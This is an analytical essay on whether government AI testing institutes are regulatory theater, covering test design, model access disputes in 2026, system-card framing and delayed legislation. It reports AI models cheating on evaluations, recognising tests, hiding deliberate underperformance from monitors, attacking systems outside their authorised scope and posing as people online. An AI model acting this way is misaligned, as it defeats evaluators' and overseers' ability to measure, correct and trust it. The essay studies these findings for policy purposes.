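Another weakness of ready-made tests is that developers have them too. A model may do well on a public test because its training data included the answers. On a public test made from real programming problems, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 12 below Claude Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own private programming test, the gaps were 36 and 19 points. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so leaked answers may not fully explain the wider gaps. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on the private test than the older Opus 4.6. A small institute that wants to catch such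 claims should put some of its scarce expert time into private tests and use Inspect for the rest.

### Problems that more staff would not solve

Even a generously funded tester can fail to get a clear answer. METR, an American nonprofit, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated unusually often. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

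METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More compute would not have solved the problem, because a cheating attempt does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it relied partly on scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

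Every model that UK AISI examined for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat in some runs. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or 67 runs out of 475, according to The Decoder. Asking the models afterwards helped little, because they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore reads the records by hand, with help from an automated monitor, before it publishes results on what a model can do. If each record took half an hour, 475 of them would take one person about six weeks. A small institute could reduce this work by running fewer tests, but its results would be less certain.

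Models may also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. According to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, a laboratory in Singapore found that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Hiding a test environment is hard even for experts. UK AISI put an open-source agent into an isolated system and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name. Good behaviour during a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

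### Which claims a small institute can check

A small institute can check a claim if it can measure the result directly or if one counterexample would refute it. Such claims include published scores on public tests, claims that safeguards stop known jailbreaks, and claims about how an open-weight model ranks against others. If testers get a model to do something its developer says it cannot do, they have refuted the claim, whatever the size of their team. Premise 1 is false for these claims if the institute can get a suitable version of the model.

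A failed attempt proves little, so a small institute can usually question a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability but can't confirm it. Its staff can ask the developer how many tokens it allowed, how many attempts it made, whether it switched off the safeguards, and how it counted cheating. Poor answers are a good reason to doubt the claim, which could still be false even if the answers are good. UK AISI has the same difficulty to a lesser degree. It expected Mythos Preview to do better with more than 100 million tokens, so its results showed only the minimum the model could do.

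A small institute cannot test claims about how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, or how well a company would detect misbehaviour by its own systems. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported bad behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. It would worry more if later models appeared better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought outsiders could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. UK AISI has begun to test the monitors that frontier companies use internally, presumably with their cooperation, but few other institutes could do the same even if a company invited them.

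## Access to unreleased models without a legal right to it

A small team can run many useful tests, but only on models it can access. The developer decides who sees a model before release, and hardly any institute outside the EU has a legal right to demand access. During 2026 the US government also began to decide who may see American models, so an institute outside the US may now need the goodwill of both the US government and the developer.

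### What each kind of access is worth

Testers can find out much more through some kinds of access than through others, and an institute may have several kinds at once.

| Kind of access | What a tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Weaknesses in the product that customers use | What the model could do if it did not refuse |
| Early version | The same weaknesses, while the developer can still repair them | Whether the released model is the same |
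| Version without safeguards | The least the model can do in dangerous fields | Whether the developer removed every safeguard |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model cheated or noticed the test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Weights | How further training changes the model | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the company follows its own safety rules | Whether the company left anything out |

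Testers who use the public interface have trouble telling whether a model that refuses a request is unable to help or merely unwilling. Their results also go out of date, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

If an institute tests an early version of a model, the developer may keep training it afterwards and release a version the institute never saw. The institute can check for changes by repeating some of its tests on the released model and comparing the scores. The UK's AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems both before and after launch, so it can make that comparison.

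If the developer has removed a model's safeguards and the model still fails a dangerous task, probably either it lacks the ability or the testers gave it too few attempts. Testers have to take the developer's word that no safeguards remain, although frequent refusals would suggest that some do.

A model's reasoning is the text it writes while working out an answer. Customers often see only a summary, but the full text can show testers plans to cheat or comments that the task looks like a test. Incriminating passages are strong evidence of a problem, but their absence is weaker evidence of good behavior, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

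The weights of a closed model are among its developer's most valuable secrets. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends giving outsiders only the access they need, for a limited time. Under such rules, few institutes would hold a leading closed model's weights. Documents and interviews are the best evidence on questions about the developer itself, such as whether its managers follow their own rules when a launch date is close.

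Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at level 1. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a single system. Level 2 requires more non-public information and covers the company's risks as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and they conclude that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they have also seen current practice firsthand.

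If they are right, UK AISI can't rule out deception by a developer either. That doesn't make its tests theater, because many false claims are probably honest mistakes or optimistic readings of a test, and a tester with an early version of the model without safeguards can catch some of those.

### Voluntary access from 2023 to early 2026

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but they took on no legal duty to do so. Within months, Politico reported that UK AISI could not get access to some of the models. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that these reports, if true, would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee asked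 the government to name any developers that had refused access, and to list the models the institute had tested and any changes developers had made or declined to make. The department responsible did not answer when Computer Weekly asked whether the institute had tested every model the companies had promised.

The arrangement seems to have worked better afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024. By November, the British and American institutes had published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before release. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, read the results in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) as evidence of significant shortcomings in both biological risk and safeguards. An institute that fears losing access has a reason to soften its findings. These two published unflattering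 results about a company that had let them in by choice, which is modest evidence that they didn't soften theirs.

In May 2026 the American institute added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had already been revised, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

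Outsiders still had trouble finding out which models the institute had access to. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a parliamentary question from that January. The questioner noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government did not give a running commentary on the models being tested.

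This secrecy may do more to support the charge of theater than the voluntary terms do. Suppose a developer submits the models it is confident about and holds back one that worries it. If the institute publishes a list of the models it has tested, readers will notice the gap and take it as a warning. Without a list, they may assume that the institute has tested every model, and trust the untested one as much as the rest. The government could fix this without a new law by naming the tested models after their release, when the developer no longer has launch plans to protect, though some developers might object. According to Brundage and colleagues, access to non-public information usually depends on individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

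### The White House steps in

American officials had begun to control access to models before the dispute with Britain. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign use of Anthropic's best models. A member of the House of Lords complained that the order gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply. The order followed another company's discovery of a jailbreak, not a systematic evaluation, according to *Check Before Launch*, in which the American think tank Third Way argues for compulsory testing. Later that month OpenAI limited its next release at the administration's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

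In August CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic now needed the government's approval to give organisations access to their most capable models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only, and did not let UK AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did get access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

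Anthropic gave no public reason for its decision. In July the institute had found Mythos 5 using fake identities in a hacking test, but the company did not link that finding to its decision, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear to it that no organisation outside the United States had the model, The Indian Express reported. A rule excluding non-US organisations would explain the decision without retaliation, although the letter does not make clear who made the rule.

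On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and described it as the policy for every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. Either American officials had finished reviewing Astra before the British tests, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

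A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, so the full extent of the loss is unclear.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The next day, Narayan confirmed in London that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg pressed him on how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

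*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, though the companies may have received the request earlier. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days when the Telegraph's report appeared, and Narayan did not say whether the institute now had it. The only model he named was Google's, whereas the September reports concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

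### A request was enough

The episode gives critics strong evidence. Even UK AISI lost early access because an American office asked two companies not to share, and it had no legal means of objecting. In November a House of Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. However, a British right of access might not have solved this problem, because the companies would then have faced opposite demands from two governments.

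How much testing the institute lost depends on the model. It could still test Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna through the public interface after their release, but it presumably lost the chance to report problems before launch, and possibly access to versions without safeguards. It could not test Mythos 5.1 at all, because only approved partners had access. Waiting doesn't help if the developer never releases the model publicly, and developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous.

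UK AISI disclosed in its letter that it did not have Mythos 5.1, and an institute that admits it lacks access is merely weak. The rest of the government was less frank. When IT Pro asked about the model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed to the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra, a different company's model. After Politico's report, the government said that Britain was a world leader in AI security and that the institute still worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. In neither response did the government say whether the institute had tested the models those two companies had just launched. It offered reassurance about those models without a check, which comes close to regulatory theater, even though the testers themselves had claimed nothing.

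### How much bargaining weight Britain has

Defenders can point out that Britain recovered its access in less than three weeks. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, who said a recent summit with King Charles III had got ministers and technology executives talking. If so, an institute with a good reputation may be able to rely on its government's influence instead of a law.

This evidence is fairly weak, because a minister has an obvious interest in presenting the result as a diplomatic success and the White House may have changed its mind for its own reasons. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the reversal suggested a softer American approach to international AI safety work in general. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), Trump's new AI task force announced two days before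 the Telegraph's report that developers must report security incidents. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the reversal, so nobody on the American side had confirmed the British account.

UK AISI still seems to have something to bargain with. Government institutes have national security information that developers lack, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. In the same article, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praises third-party testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count dozens of vulnerabilities that UK AISI has found in unreleased models. Companies that want to avoid an embarrassing launch have reason to value this work. The American institute, which could in principle replace UK AISI, had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported.

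Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless think that the institute can no longer take its access for granted, and they note growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. Developers that can get more testing at home have less reason to argue with the White House on Britain's behalf. Some of the institute's bargaining power also comes from Britain's position as a close American ally that can arrange a meeting with a king, advantages a smaller country could not gain by building a better institute.

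### Other countries' institutes

There is little public evidence that any other country's institute has tested a leading developer's model before release. UK AISI was reportedly the only foreign body with access to the first Mythos model in April 2026, and by September no foreign body had Mythos 5.1. The institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and France therefore had neither model, nor did the EU AI Office, despite its legal powers. The 42 models that South Korea had evaluated were all already public.

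Other developers may be more generous, and some agreements may be confidential. But an institute with few staff is in a weak position to negotiate access. Developers set the rules for access case by case, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, so the institute has no common standard to invoke. It has to persuade each company that its testers would find something the British and American ones would miss. Tests in a neglected language might do that, but another set of hacking tests probably wouldn't. The developer would also have to trust the institute to protect an unreleased model from theft.

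A smaller institute might instead learn what UK AISI found. In February 2025 a British minister promised to share UK AISI's research with allies, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). That could be valuable, but the smaller institute could not repeat the tests it relied on. The White House also seems unlikely to let results about an unreleased model circulate freely if it objects to sharing the model. For unreleased models, the access half of premise 1 is largely true of the smaller institutes, regardless of what they could do if they had the right version. It is true of UK AISI only some of the time, and UK AISI cannot control when.

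### Models that an institute can test without permission

Once a developer has released a closed model, an institute can buy access like any other customer, but usually only with the safeguards switched on. Another American order like the one in June could cut off this access too.

Open-weight models give an institute with no agreements the most secure access. The review process that the Trump administration was finalising in August applied only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Even if a government later stopped downloads, institutes that already had a copy could keep testing it. They could remove the safeguards and read the full reasoning if they had the hardware to run the model.

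Nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. If UK AISI finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model the week after launch, the developer can still repair the flaw or withdraw the model. A small institute that finds the same flaw in an open-weight model can warn people, but it can't stop them from using the copies they have. Early access would therefore be most valuable for open-weight models, even though they are the easiest to test after release, and an institute still has to ask the developer for it.

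## Whether an institute's involvement makes developers' claims look better checked than they are

Small teams and restricted access make an institute weak, but it becomes theater only if people also trust developers more than its tests justify. That is premise 2 of the charge, and critics who claim it are describing legitimation.

An exaggerated impression of how well a developer's claims were checked could build up in steps. A developer names the institute in a system card, and a minister cites the partnership. Journalists report that the government tested the model, and their readers conclude that the government approved it. Details such as how long the testers had or what they found can drop out along the way without anyone lying. Cards, speeches and articles are public, so outsiders can check how developers, ministers and journalists describe the tests. Readers' conclusions are much harder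 to observe, and that step has the least evidence.

### What system cards include

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a safety overview that does not mention UK AISI. In it, OpenAI claims that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope, and that it is better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend.

Much later, the card includes a less reassuring test by UK AISI. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked software projects that were not part of the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs.

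The card also lists the test's limits. Other AI models simulated the internet, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, so UK AISI was unsure how far the result would apply to real systems. The institute looked for only "a small band of undesired behaviors" and might have missed others.

In a separate set of tests, UK AISI examined abilities that could help Astra hide misbehaviour from a monitor. Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. But the institute had little time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors. According to the card, the institute "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model", so a careful reader is unlikely to mistake its involvement for approval.

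The card's section on the hacking exercises has no figure for Sol. UK AISI published one on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. With OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of simulated runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. The set-up may have differed from the card's, so the 29.2% and the card's 12% are not directly comparable, but the new model did much worse than the old one on the institute's test.

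OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave customers who read it a very different impression. It reports an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be true, since the tests put the models in different situations. In the card, OpenAI warned that its test of attacks on decoy systems gave limited evidence about other tasks.

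So UK AISI's work did little to make OpenAI's claim about Astra's alignment more believable. Readers who reached the institute's results had a reason to doubt the claim, and those who read only the overview didn't see the institute mentioned. But publishing an unflattering government test may have made OpenAI look candid, and so led readers to put more trust in the parts of the card that no outsider checked.

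In the card for Claude Opus 5, the institute's name appears closer to a reassuring claim. The summary lists five hacking tests "alongside external cyber range testing from the UK AI Security Institute". (A cyber range is a simulated network.) Anthropic then writes that "testing shows" the model is better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but falls short of Mythos 5. Readers of the summary can't tell how much of that conclusion rests on UK AISI's testing.

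Two older Anthropic cards each have a section called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI" in a chapter on biological risk. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's own safety policy, so the heading puts a government body's name next to a threshold that the company set. The section is less than a page long in both cards.

An institute's bad result can also appear under a good headline. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, reports that UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers complained that Anthropic had reported the decline "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They found comparable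 declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and thought the problem was common to the industry. The ratio alone does not show how dangerous the model is, because seven times a very low rate could still be low.

### What ministers and journalists pass on

In August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. He said only the United States had the same access. This was roughly true at the time. Early access is not evidence of how a model performed, but a listener could easily take it as a sign that the models were safe.

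Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, went further. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he told The New York Times, whose report appears in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. He said marking it was the job of democratic institutions. UK AISI publishes only some of its results, and a company can release a model that does badly, but the comparison with homework suggests that each model gets a mark and that a bad mark has consequences.

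None of three press articles on UK AISI presents its testing as proof that a model is safe, though three is a tiny sample. Mint's headline calls UK AISI a "watchdog" that Britain has already built, although UK AISI, unlike most watchdogs, cannot order a company to do anything. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* is more careful, and warns in its summary that the model had attacked a network with no active defences. GlobalCapital, a trade publication for the capital markets, used UK AISI's findings in *The UK needs better AI governance* to argue that Britain's light-touch rules looked untenable.

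Readers may also misunderstand what a test means in AI. Engineers in older industries often test against a limit that society has accepted. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI has no agreed limit. They accuse developers and AI safety organisations of borrowing engineering terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety cases" and weakening their meaning, which leaves only "a veneer of safety".

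Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. They are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, and they did not measure what the public believes. But their point about limits applies to UK AISI's test of Astra, which found attacks in 60 of 499 runs. Nobody has agreed how many would be too many, so the result is neither a pass nor a fail. OpenAI itself decided that the number was acceptable when it released the model.

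### How wrong a reader could be

A reader who treats "the government tested it" as "it passed" may be slightly wrong or very wrong, depending on the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new model in ten is dangerous and that a test wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and 855 of the 900 safe ones pass. The table compares a strong test, which catches 90% of the dangerous models, with a weak one that catches 20%.

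| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that the test catches | 90 | 20 |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 | 80 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model which passed is dangerous | 10 in 865, about 1.2% | 80 in 935, about 8.6% |

Before any test, the chance that the model was dangerous was 10%. A pass on the weak test lowers it only to 8.6%. An audience that assumes the model passed the strong test will put the chance at 1.2% and underestimate the danger about sevenfold. The error comes from that assumption, because an audience that knows the weak test catches only one dangerous model in five is not misled.

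The error could be larger because institutes seldom announce that a model has passed, so readers may infer a pass from the model's release. If the developer would have released the model whatever the result, the release gives no information about the test, and the chance of danger is still 10%. A reader who assumes the model passed the strong test then underestimates the danger almost ninefold.

But testing can also make models safer, because developers can fix the problems it finds. If developers fixed all 20 dangerous models that the weak test caught and then released everything, 80 of the 1,000 released models, or 8%, would be dangerous. With the strong test, only 1% would be. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, said that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. A tested model is therefore probably somewhat safer than an untested one, even if the public never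 hears the result.

Nobody can say which column of the table real tests resemble. To estimate what share of dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need a fair number of models they know to be dangerous and the test's scores for them. That share surely differs between dangers. Finding one working jailbreak proves that the problem exists, but a model that hides an ability is much harder to catch.

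According to the system card, OpenAI tested this second case with Astra. It told the model to answer badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. Software that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform by choice. But an outside institute, which has less time and sees less of the model, would presumably be no better than OpenAI at catching a model that did.

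Some testers openly say when a good result means little. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In 41% to 51% of cases, depending on how long it could think, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore believed that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Readers of that statement would have little reason to trust Astra more because of Apollo's test.

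### Whether testers can afford to embarrass developers

UK AISI is also less independent than an audience may assume, because it relies on developers' goodwill for early access and so has a reason not to annoy them. Anthropic left the institute out of testing Mythos 5.1 a month after the institute published damaging results about several companies' models. Even if the two events were unrelated, a cautious manager at the institute might hesitate to publish such results again.

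Hiring also ties institutes to developers. UK AISI's roughly 100 employees come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express. People who have worked at a developer may give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt, and some may hope to return to a better-paid job there. But they also know how the company tests its models and where it is likely to have cut corners. An institute that refused to hire them would be more independent but probably worse at testing.

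The UK AI Security Institute's home page features a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, under a headline about "deepening" their partnership. The institute also tests Google's Gemini models. Investors would object if an accountancy firm advertised a similar partnership with a company it audited, although joint research is normal among scientists and may give the institute technical knowledge it could not get otherwise.

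Publication may matter more than either. UK AISI gives its findings to the company first, which makes sense when a working attack could help criminals. The New York Times watched the red team get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon and agreed not to name the system, so the public learned that a company's safeguards had failed but not which company's. When results appear in a system card, the developer decides where they go and what surrounds them. An institute can correct this by publishing its own report, as UK AISI did with the comparison between Astra and Sol, but by then many readers have stopped paying attention.

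Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a role that would make the association much more explicit. UK AISI would help set requirements for British firms that test AI systems, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. Companies could use the certificate as a mark of quality. The scheme might reduce false assurance if each certificate stated exactly which tests the firm was competent to run. But it would also give the institute a stake in the growth of the testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that the role would take UK AISI beyond its current remit.

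### Claims of capture

Some critics claim that industry already controls the institutes. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) called the American institute "classic regulatory capture". It cited the institute's support from large technology companies, the industry insiders on its staff, and its creation without an act of Congress. These facts are compatible with capture, but companies might also support an institute because they find its tests useful or prefer it to a stricter regulator. The article also warned that big companies could use the institute to stifle competitors. That would be difficult because the institute can't make binding rules, although its voluntary standards might suit large firms better than small ones.

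*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a more careful version of this concern from Araujo, Fort and Guest's study of the first institutes. Close ties with companies might undermine an institute's impartiality, and the problem is hard to avoid because the institute needs good relations to get access to models. This is an inference from incentives, but it gives a reason to watch for capture, and it applies to almost every institute without a legal right to see models.

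The worry has influenced proposals for new bodies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international group that would look for AI systems that have escaped human control, using mostly public information. The group would have to be independent of frontier developers and funded from outside the industry. Institutes would connect it to information that isn't public. This division of labour is sensible if the institutes' ties to developers are both useful and a risk.

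Critics also object to what an institute looks for. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), UK AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, and its change of name from "safety" to "security" put civil society's concerns outside its scope. The critics have a point about legitimation, whether or not industry influenced the change. Someone worried about discrimination by AI may read that the government's institute has tested a model and assume the tests covered discrimination, but UK AISI's tests of Astra were about hacking, sabotage and monitoring.

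Direct evidence of capture would be an institute softening a draft report after a company objected, or a pattern of gentler reports for companies that gave more access. Leaked correspondence or testimony from former staff could reveal either. The claims above rest on incentives and appearances, which make capture plausible but can't show that it has happened.

### Findings that embarrassed developers

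Published results are the best evidence against capture, and UK AISI has published many that are unflattering to developers. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Claude and Gemini, according to The Indian Express. They got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

In August 2026 UK AISI reported on 122 test runs in which models had access to the real internet. It found 19 unsanctioned actions online in 10 of the runs, or about one run in twelve. GlobalCapital reported that the models, which included Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to insert malicious code into real software and had posed as people to do it. The report embarrassed UK AISI as well as the companies, because the actions happened during its own tests. An institute that existed mainly to reassure people would have had good reason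 not to publish it. The September result on Astra followed while the institute still depended on OpenAI for access.

Some alarming results can help a developer. A finding that a model can take over a simulated company network warns the public, but it is also evidence to customers that the model is very capable. The Decoder's headline about GPT-5.5 matching Claude Mythos could have come from a product comparison. Findings that safeguards failed, or that a model attacked systems it should have left alone, are more convincing signs of an institute's independence because the developer gains nothing from them.

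Outsiders see the bad results an institute published but not any it may have held back, so the published ones show only that the institute does not suppress everything. Adverse findings are also less relevant to the charge of theater if few people read them. Even if UK AISI is fully independent, people who never read its reports might still trust a developer too much.

Most of this evidence is British. The institutes of Japan, Canada and France have published far less about leading models, so it is largely unclear whether they would publish a finding that hurt a company. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contradicted Z.ai's claims about the model's coding ability, but an American agency risks very little by criticising a Chinese company.

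### What would show legitimation directly

Researchers could test premise 2 with a fairly simple experiment. Three groups would read the same summary of a system card and estimate how likely the model is to cause serious harm. The second group would also read a sentence saying that a government institute had tested the model, and the third would read that sentence plus an explanation of what the institute had not been able to test. If the sentence lowered people's estimates and the explanation raised them again, institutes could fix much of the problem by insisting that developers print these limits next to the institute's name.

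An increase in trust would not prove the charge, because a good test should make people trust a claim more. The researchers would have to compare the change in people's estimates with the change the test justified, as in the worked example. If a sentence about a strong test halved people's estimates, even that might be too small a change.

Decisions that cost money would be better evidence than survey answers. An investment prospectus might cite institute testing as evidence that a product is safe, or a public buyer might accept it in place of its own checks. An insurer might charge less for a model that an institute had tested, and a developer might rely on the testing in court after an accident. In each case, a researcher could ask whether the people involved knew what the tests had covered.

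It is unclear whether evidence of this kind exists. The critics discussed here argue from wording and incentives. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say UK AISI could support government purchasing in future, which suggests that public buyers do not yet rely heavily on its work.

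## Whether institutes delay binding regulation

The claim that institutes do net harm depends on premise 3, that their reassurance displaces binding rules. To prove this, a critic would have to show that a government would have passed a law without an institute. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence is what governments promised, what they did and how they explained themselves.

### How an institute could hold up a law

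An institute could slow legislation in several ways. Ministers can point to it when someone asks why there is no law, or say they need to wait for its findings. They may also fear that a law would make developers less willing to hand over their models, which matters only to a government that needs developers' permission to test them. Voters who believe that somebody is checking AI may stop asking for rules, much as Edelman thought voters did with electricity prices.

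British voters still seem to want AI regulation. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie's article urging Andy Burnham to legislate once he became prime minister, cites polls in which 78% of the public wanted the government to regulate AI in early 2025, 89% wanted an independent AI regulator that December, and 85% wanted stronger laws in 2026. The questions differed, so the figures don't show a trend. But support this high more than two years after the institute's launch suggests that it hasn't satisfied the public. Many respondents had probably never heard of the institute, in which case it can't have reassured them.

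A government may also have decided against a law first, then founded an institute to have something to show. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that favours regulation, described roughly that order of events. Most governments, including the British one, had chosen not to make binding rules for advanced AI, and several had set up institutes instead. In such cases the institute takes the place of a law, but the country would have had no law even without the institute.

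### Britain's promised bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had no plans for binding rules on frontier developers when it founded the British institute. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and that year's King's Speech made a similar commitment. Labour therefore thought Britain needed a law even with the institute in place.

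In January 2025 the government agreed with a parliamentary committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation. It said it would shortly publish a consultation on its proposals, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to give the institute a statutory basis, although the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

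Neither law has appeared. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and Rough found in October that ministers had introduced no such legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make AI safety regulations, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power.

The fate of the second promise is slight evidence against displacement. If ministers had seen the institute as a substitute for regulation, they could have passed a short bill to secure it and dropped the rest. They did neither, which looks more like a general reluctance to legislate on AI.

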